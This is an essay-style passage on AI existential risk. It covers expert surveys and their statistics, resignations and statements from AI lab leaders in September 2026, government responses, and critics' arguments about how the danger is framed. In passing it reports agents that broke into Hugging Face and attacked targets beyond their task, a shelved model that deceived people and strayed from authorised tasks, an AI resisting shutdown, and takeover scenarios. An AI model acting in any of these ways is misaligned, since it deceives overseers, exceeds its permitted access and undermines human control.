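By 2023 the warnings were much blunter. In March the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading company paused. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (reproduced in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks,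 signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The sentence gave no probability, proposed no policy and committed nobody to anything, so people who disagreed about the remedy could easily sign it together. The heads of the companies could also sign it and continue building the technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk have put the danger at around 10 to 25 per cent in interviews while their companies continue developing AI at full speed.

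### What the surveys asked and found

Surveys reach researchers who never sign letters. The main ones differ so much in wording that their results can't form a single trend.

| Survey | Who answered, with response rate where known | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups (31%) | Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | Average chance of "extremely bad": 18% |
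| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences (21%) | Same topic, stricter definition | Median chance of "extremely bad": 5% |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2021 | 75 specialists in AI safety and governance (56%) | Which scenario caused an existential catastrophe, supposing AI had caused one | No clear favourite |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences (about 17%) | "Extremely bad" outcome; extinction or similar disempowerment | Medians of 5% and 5–10% |
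| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues (15%) | As in 2022 | Medians of 5% and 5–10% |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 international experts | Catastrophic outcomes from each of 24 risks by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | A standing panel of AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, at some point by 2100 | Median of 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

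In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050. On average, respondents across all four groups put the chance of an "extremely bad" result, meaning an existential catastrophe, at 18 per cent, but the most cited AI researchers put it at only 8 per cent. This supports Etzioni's complaint, though only 29 of those researchers replied.

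Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used a more demanding definition in their 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But when they asked another group when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the researchers do not know why they are 69 years apart.

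They also asked the researchers about Good's old argument. The median respondent gave an even chance that, once AI did nearly all research, a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The AAAI panel had been sceptical of this in 2009. The two groups are hard to compare, because the panel had 25 hand-picked members and many younger people have since joined the field. The change may owe as much to these newcomers as to anyone changing their mind.

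Optimism and worry often went together. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more.

### What a median of 5 per cent means

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one version of the 2023 question, which asked about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 researchers who received this version, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

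The two figures can differ so much because the median ignores how worried the most worried people are. If nine researchers gave answers of 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 67 per cent, the median would be the middle answer, 5, and the mean would be 16.2. If the most worried person moved from 67 to 95, the median would stay at 5 and the mean would rise to 19.3. A government that thought each researcher equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a 40 per cent chance of disaster adds substantially to the overall risk even if only one adviser in nine believes in it.

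The figure covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and it does not mean, as some readers assume, that 5 per cent of researchers expect extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written to answer critics of the surveys, Katja Grace acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the figure, because some respondents described other disasters when asked to explain their answers.

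The answers are also inconsistent. Grace's team asked a second group a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human *inability to control* AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, but the median answer was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the broader question. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to picture. Answers that double when the question changes slightly are rough impressions, so the difference between 5 per cent and 3 or 8 shouldn't be given much weight.

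The respondents' estimates might even be far too high. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, people gave chances of extinction almost a million times lower when they first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who means one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1 per cent, not 5, and that many respondents gave 10 per cent or more. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 per cent of the 2023 sample did so. Her reply convincingly explains what the respondents meant, but they might still have changed their answers after thinking more about small probabilities.

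Expertise in building AI also brings little skill at predicting it. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, came fourteen years before that date.

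The median does refute the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously. Grace writes that people have often assumed or stated this, and she considers correcting it one of the main uses of the surveys. A rough impression from thousands of researchers is enough to correct it.

### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

About 85 per cent of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom Grace's team contacted in 2023 did not take part. One reader of the resulting paper, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had not bothered to open the survey. If so, the sample would exaggerate the field's worry, an error known as *non-response bias*, which is a form of selection bias.

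A hypothetical example shows how strong the bias would have to be. Suppose 30 per cent of all researchers would give at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If 20 per cent of these worried researchers reply and 13 per cent of the others do, the overall response rate is about 15 per cent. This modest difference in willingness to reply raises the worried share from 30 per cent of the field to about 40 per cent of the sample. But if only 10 per cent of the field were worried, 60 per cent of them and 10 per cent of everyone else would have to reply to produce the same sample.

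A difference that large is hard to believe. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress without mentioning risk, participants received $50, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. The best check is to look at people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out the survey, and their median answer was also 5 per cent.

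When researchers asked a version of the same question at a public Harvard event on AI's existential risk, the audience's average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent. This audience was small and had chosen to attend, so its average does not represent the views of any wider group.

Specialists in AI safety know the arguments best, but many entered the field because they already found them convincing. Researchers in other areas of AI may lean the other way, since people seldom devote a career to a technology they think will ruin the world. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. They might worry more if they read more, but it is equally possible that people who find the arguments implausible at first stop reading. In the 2023 survey, respondents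 who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates than those who had not, which suggests that familiarity matters less than either side supposes.

Specialists also disagree about how the disaster would happen. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett described five scenarios: a takeover by a single superintelligence, the two halves of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each scenario was to be the cause. The respondents spread their estimates fairly evenly, gave considerable probability to scenarios not on the list, and had little confidence in their answers. The survey is a useful correction to public debate, which is mostly about the first scenario.

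### The newest surveys

Two recent studies cover smaller disasters, so their far more pessimistic results don't necessarily mean that experts have changed their minds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The world has survived many events on that scale. A bad enough wave of fraud could cost $100 billion, given that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025.

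The other study, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and practised forecasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25 per cent chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 15 per cent by 2031. The Delphi experts gave each of 18 risks, with outcomes at least as bad, a chance of more than 10 per cent over nearly the same period. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be over 85 per cent.

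Both groups can be right only if the 18 risks overlap almost completely, or if the Delphi experts counted damage that builds up gradually, as damage from misinformation might, while the panel had to imagine a single event. A headline about experts expecting an "AI catastrophe" is almost meaningless without the definition they used.

The Institute's question about a global catastrophe is closer to the fears in the takeover scenarios. It defined such a catastrophe as AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 5 and 10 per cent. The median expert therefore thinks a catastrophe is unlikely this century in either case but more likely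 if AI progresses quickly, whereas some critics think the speed of progress has little to do with the danger.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and announced he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

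According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure of the race, though he did not call it a sham. Researchers saw the hazards and carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. This is nearly the situation in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race.

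The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Hubinger's estimate is far above the expert panel's. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, while Hubinger gave more than twice that chance to AI killing everyone by 2036. He may know things the panel does not, since he works with unreleased models, but he also belongs to a group who chose their work because they feared this outcome. Nobody is well placed to estimate the chance of extinction, but Hubinger should know whether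 his own team has a plan, so his remark about the missing plan is better evidence than his percentage.

A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet by infecting its computers.

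In 2023, Amodei had thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now argued that an extra year or two would be very useful. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency, though it also means a company decides for itself when caution has become worthwhile.

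Under his three-step plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk welcomed the proposal. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

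President Trump was among those who dismissed the fears. The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, agreed with him on this point, arguing that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. That claim contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Franzen's stronger argument is that people could fight back with comparably powerful AIs of their own, but this depends on those AIs being aligned.

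### What anyone has given up

A company gives up little by issuing warnings if they don't change what it builds, and some critics think the warnings even help sell the product. A better test of seriousness is whether people give something up or commit to doing so later. Coxon gave up his job, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

The table applies the same test to the main responses.

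| Response | Whom it binds | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Nobody | None |
| American order on foreign access to two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Anthropic | Lost access for foreign users |
| EU powers over general-purpose AI, August 2026 | Companies offering models in the EU | Work to comply, with fines possible |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic, September 2026 | Anthropic, by its own promise | Some secrecy and staff time |
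| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, by its own decision | A planned release |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody legally | Little |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Nobody unless it passes | None |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Nobody | None |
| António Guterres's call for a global framework, November 2026 | Nobody | None |

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is the clearest case of a company giving something up. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Withholding a finished model in the middle of a race is expensive, and the decision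 shows that a failed evaluation can stop a release, which was one of the barriers in Sienicki and Sienicki's sequence. But the delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and no law would have prevented the company from releasing the first model.

Anthropic's record is mixed. Outside evaluators have begun work, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with compulsory testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed a firmer pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. A promise that a company can withdraw is still useful, because withdrawing it is embarrassing, but it is much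 weaker than a law.

The White House accord has the same weakness, because it is voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six AI companies agreed on 29 September to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) adds that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

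Governments have taken a few binding steps, though none is mainly about extinction. In June 2026 the American government used its export powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American order did not count as such a block because both models were already out.

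The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders promised the bill the day after Coxon's resignation and introduced it that month with Representative Greg Casar. According to a critical article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. It has not become law. Its sponsors risked little by proposing it, but a recorded vote would show which members of Congress would give up some of AI's benefits to avoid the danger.

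An American ban would also leave China free to continue, so an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, attracted attention in November. It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit China to anything, and a government that intended to race might publish one to encourage its rivals to slow down. Still, officials who had read it would find it harder to dismiss the danger as an American invention, which would help anyone trying to negotiate a limit.

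On 23 November, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked for something close to such a limit. He wanted countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot make any country take part. The United States and China would both have to accept inspectors they do not control, and neither has offered to.

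## Disputes over how the danger should be framed

Many of the AI industry's fiercest critics disliked the warnings of September 2026. They agreed that the companies were doing harm, but thought talk of extinction hid that harm, advertised the companies' products or retold a religious story. Other critics expect AI to change the world about as fast as electricity did. Most of these objections are about who gives the warnings and what the warnings leave out, so they could be right even if superintelligence is dangerous.

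### Distraction from present harms

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, pointed out that the executives issued their warnings just as Americans of different political views were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. She thought guessing what the executives really believed was a waste of time. Whatever they believed, she argued, talk of extinction was "highly convenient" for them because it let them avoid addressing the harm their products were already doing. Critics usually list misinformation, biased decisions and the loss of privacy among these harms.

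*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument from newspaper articles and blogs. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract people from present harms.

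Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused the investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it excited investors and alarmed other people at the same time. Extra money could also pay for work on both present and future problems. Uuk, one of Swoboda's colleagues on the work, is employed by the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, but that doesn't affect the point about cause and effect.

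The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophe, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. Hoes announced the result in a post that referred to "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, criticized the phrase but noted that any bias Hoes had was probably against the finding.

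This is good evidence about individual readers over a short period, but years of headlines might have effects that a few headlines in an experiment did not. A person answering a survey can also be very worried about ten things at once, whereas a parliamentary committee that uses four of its ten days of hearings on extinction has only six left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

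International AI summits concentrated on safety in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. This shift allows a rough test of whether concern about extinction had been crowding out other subjects in government. If it had, laws and enforcement on bias and privacy should have advanced faster after Paris. Researchers could count hearings, grants and prosecutions before and after the summit, though the change of US administration that year would make the results hard to interpret.

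Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to distract people from other concerns about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to win public support for AI regulation, found that campaigns about extinction had not mobilised people for long, and that concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. This is consistent with polls in which AI is a political priority for few of the people who think extinction is likely.

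Work on present harms and work on existential risk can also overlap. If Kasirzadeh is right that small harms gradually weaken society until a shock destroys it, reducing disinformation today reduces existential risk too. The overlap is smaller for a sudden takeover, because a law against biased hiring software would do little to stop an AI that was hiding its goals.

### The industry's interest

In October 2026 the science writer Ball argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had imposed the story of AI's danger on everyone else. He found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had caused a panic when the warnings were years old. He complained that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best and barely asked where their claims came from. In his account, Silicon Valley has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond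 ordinary understanding, and their supposed brilliance makes the inventions seem dangerous.

Other critics emphasise money. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argues that stories about escaping agents win press coverage and impress investors, while the companies' damage to the environment is the greater threat. A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the warnings belonged to a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

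A warning from someone who profits from it deserves less weight, but it doesn't become evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener puts the chance of serious danger at 10 per cent. An executive who benefits from the publicity would give a warning with a probability of 80 per cent if the danger were serious and 60 per cent if it were not. By Bayes' rule, hearing the warning should raise the listener's estimate to

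(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 13 per cent.

Now suppose an employee has to resign to give the same warning, and there is a 10 per cent chance they would do so if the danger were serious and a 5 per cent chance if it were not. The estimate then rises to 18 per cent. The second warning counts for more because the employee would be less willing to give it without good reason.

Some of the people who warned of the danger gave up jobs or risked losing money, which is hard to explain as salesmanship. Coxon gave up his job, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.) These people may still be wrong, and their warnings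 are not fully independent, because several of them worked together and heard the same arguments.

The idea is also much older than the AI industry, so Butler, Turing and Wiener had no AI company to promote. Computer firms that joined the argument usually tried to reassure people. Samuel, Wiener's critic, worked for IBM, which later denied that its chess matches set people against machines. More recently Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Companies can gain by playing the danger down as well as by playing it up, so their interest does not show which view is correct.

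Ball (2026) goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, partly because most of their predictions have been wrong. Many were wrong, some by overestimating progress and others by underestimating it. Researchers expected an AI victory at Go about ten years later than it happened, so their record is also a reason to distrust their reassurances.

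The critics have better evidence on remedies. The White House accord of September 2026, for example, relies largely on the companies to regulate themselves. Someone who fully accepts the warnings could still object to letting the companies write the rules.

Treating all claims about AI's power as advertising also has drawbacks. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) argues that the political left has mocked AI instead of preparing for it, and has ceded the debate to the right. Senator Sanders is a prominent exception. When he took up existential risk, a guest on Bender's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, lamented that he had "bought it hook, line, and sinker". But his long record on workers' rights makes it unlikely that he was trying to promote the industry.

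### Religion and science fiction

The religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci made the comparison with religion in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses describe a corrupt world that will soon give way to a perfect one, where the faithful will live in new, purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others, who expected human minds to leave their biological bodies and live on in machines.

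Geraci's comparison fits the hopes about AI better than the fears. The beetle-labelling AI resists shutdown only to score more points, and nobody is saved at the end. Gradual loss of control resembles an apocalypse even less, because there is no day on which everything changes. The apocalyptic pattern is easier to see where some people combine hope and fear. Lennard finds "theological overtones" in the idea that humanity is approaching a threshold beyond which lies either destruction or salvation, and Good wrote in similar terms in 1959.

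In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies AI's social harms, and the philosopher Émile Torres examined seven movements behind the idea, which they grouped under the acronym TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, which aims to improve people through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres traced the movements back to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that their ideals motivate both the people racing to build general AI and many of those who fear it. The history supports part of this argument. For example, Yudkowsky's institute set out to build superhuman AI before it began warning against it.

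None of this settles whether the fear is justified. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic bombs, and a year later he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that made such bombs possible. In 1844 thousands of Americans waited for Christ to return on 22 October, the date a preacher had worked out from the Bible, but the day passed without his return. People could not tell whether either idea was right from its source in fiction or religion, and had to check it against physical evidence or events.

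Where a belief came from matters when people use the number of believers as evidence. If a hundred specialists joined the field through the same few books and mailing lists, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached the same view separately. This weakens appeals to the opinions of AI safety specialists. It affects the 2023 survey of AI researchers less, because even respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median estimate of 5 per cent.

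Some critics make a similar complaint about science fiction. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), stories in which AI develops a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, calls reliance on such stories the "Skynet fallacy" and thinks they express fear without pointing to realistic policies. Butterick is a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over AI, so he is not an ally of the industry. Yet he considers a catastrophe from failed alignment much more likely than one from a malignant machine, and accepts that AI agents can hack their way out of containment. He mainly objects to the film version of AI running amok, which most safety researchers also reject.

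People who describe technology in opposing ways sometimes want similar things. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares MIRI with the investor Marc Andreessen and with DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. Andreessen sees technology as the source of human progress. MIRI regards AI as capable of both great progress and complete destruction. DAIR rejects the choice between threat and saviour, and treats technology as a matter of politics and power. But DAIR and MIRI, unlike Andreessen, both support restraint. DAIR insists that deciding not to build something can be right, and MIRI wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

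### Powerful technology, slow institutions

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that AI is important but dispute how it will change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity and the internet, which they also consider normal technologies. In their account, someone invents a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products. People then decide to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to make good use of them. Each stage can only happen so fast, so they expect the largest effects to take decades even if AI itself improves quickly.

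Slow stages limit how much AI can speed up a process such as drug development. Suppose that finding a drug takes four years and testing it on patients takes eight. An AI that finds the drug instantly reduces the total from twelve years to eight, and more intelligence at that stage cannot reduce it further. Air traffic control, a real example of a slow institution, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of failing to modernise it are plain.

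The usual reply is that a sufficiently capable AI would remove the obstacles itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains that it could learn each organisation's habits, train its own users and redesign the work. People who expect this also point out that electricity took decades to raise productivity but still transformed the economy, so disappointing figures today prove little. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, disputes both the slow spread and the speed limits. It also rejects the claims that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible and that people can control AI without aligning it.

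The last claim matters most for takeover. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. On safety, they think people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also hold that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against both points, because the agent did the damage during a test, before anyone had released it as a product. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary security would have stopped it, but OpenAI's own containment failed even though it is one of the best-equipped companies in the world.

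Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, one of the main ways an AI could take over would not work. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that nothing about evolution would have brought people to the highest possible level of either skill. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes the tools people use, so it improves as the tools do. This argument works well for forecasting elections, but in a takeover, the tools people would use to resist persuasion would include other AI systems, and people would first have to know that those systems could be trusted.

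The table shows how far slow adoption alone protects against each scenario.

| Scenario | What slow adoption makes less likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | An AI that runs factories, armies and ministries within months | An AI that takes over computers without waiting for anyone to adopt it |
| Gradual loss of control | A handover too quick for institutions to adjust | The same handover spread over several decades |
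| Coup | Rapid replacement of soldiers and officials | A small group with exclusive access to the best AI |
| Misuse by small groups | Very little | Attacks by people who need no organisation's approval |
| Race or war | A winner who quickly dominates the world economy | An attack by a government that wrongly expects such a winner |

Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that an attacker does not have to go through slow organisational change. Their case against panic over misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society prepares.

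The second row may look more favorable to them than it is. The republic lost control of its tax office over fifteen years, and every step suited the institutions that took it. A gradual change gives people time to object, but they still have to do so before the old system is gone.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan chart responses by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They place many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics among those who take only the potential seriously, because both groups expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. They place people who mainly want to protect existing institutions among those who take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and his co-authors place themselves in the quadrant they want to fill, where people take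 both seriously.

They now plan to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, a subject the 2025 essay barely discussed. Their first tests suggest that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers firmly rejected papers by leading agents. AI has made much faster progress on tasks where success is easy to check, such as proving theorems. If this gap lasts, an intelligence explosion will be slower than the mathematical results suggest.

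The plan would speed up drug testing and reform slow institutions so that people get more of AI's benefits. But the slowness of institutions is also one of the main reasons given for expecting a manageable future, and each obstacle that reformers remove for good purposes may make it easier to hand over control to AI. Reformers could try to remove only the harmful delays, but people often disagree about which delays are harmful and which are protective.

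### How words point to remedies

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the label for an incident affects what people blame and which remedies they seek. People who call it an *accident* will look for a technical fault and ask for better tests. They can easily forget that OpenAI had seen warning signs, and handling those is a matter for managers. People who call it *rogue AI* blame the machine, so they naturally favor stronger containment and constant monitoring. That phrase also suggests rebellion, although the agent was trying to succeed at the task it had been set.

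The term *loss of control* leads people to ask who was supposed to be in charge and whether they could have stopped the agent. It is the most useful of these terms for the gradual scenarios, where no machine malfunctions or rebels and the remedy is to keep trained staff and a way to return control to them. *Existential risk* focuses attention on the worst possible outcome, and so on pauses, bans and treaties. By that standard the break-in looks trivial because nobody died, unless people treat it as a warning about stronger systems.

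Swoboda and colleagues found that both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell what the disagreement is about. They cite Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, who switched between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks", and Bengio, who used terms just as loosely while arguing the opposite case. They propose keeping "existential risk" mainly for human extinction. This would make the term clearer, but a law that used it in that sense would not cover a future in which people survived under a government they could not change.

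Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, prefer to focus on how society builds AI into its institutions rather than on the worst imaginable outcome. Regulators today can inspect a hospital's dependence on software but cannot inspect a superintelligence. This approach suits gradual scenarios well, though it could miss a sudden takeover that began inside a developer's own computers, before any hospital had the system.

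Comparisons influence people in the same way. Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium, which is hard to make and replace. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the same policy would fail for AI, because the main techniques are public and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They compare AI instead to the internet, where people responded to computer worms by fixing software and paying researchers to report its flaws, without restricting access to computers. They recommend building the same kind of resilience for AI, including better protection for schools, hospitals and power grids and closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help against criminals and terrorists whatever AI turns out to be, but they would help less against a misaligned AI that hospitals and power grids already relied on for defence.
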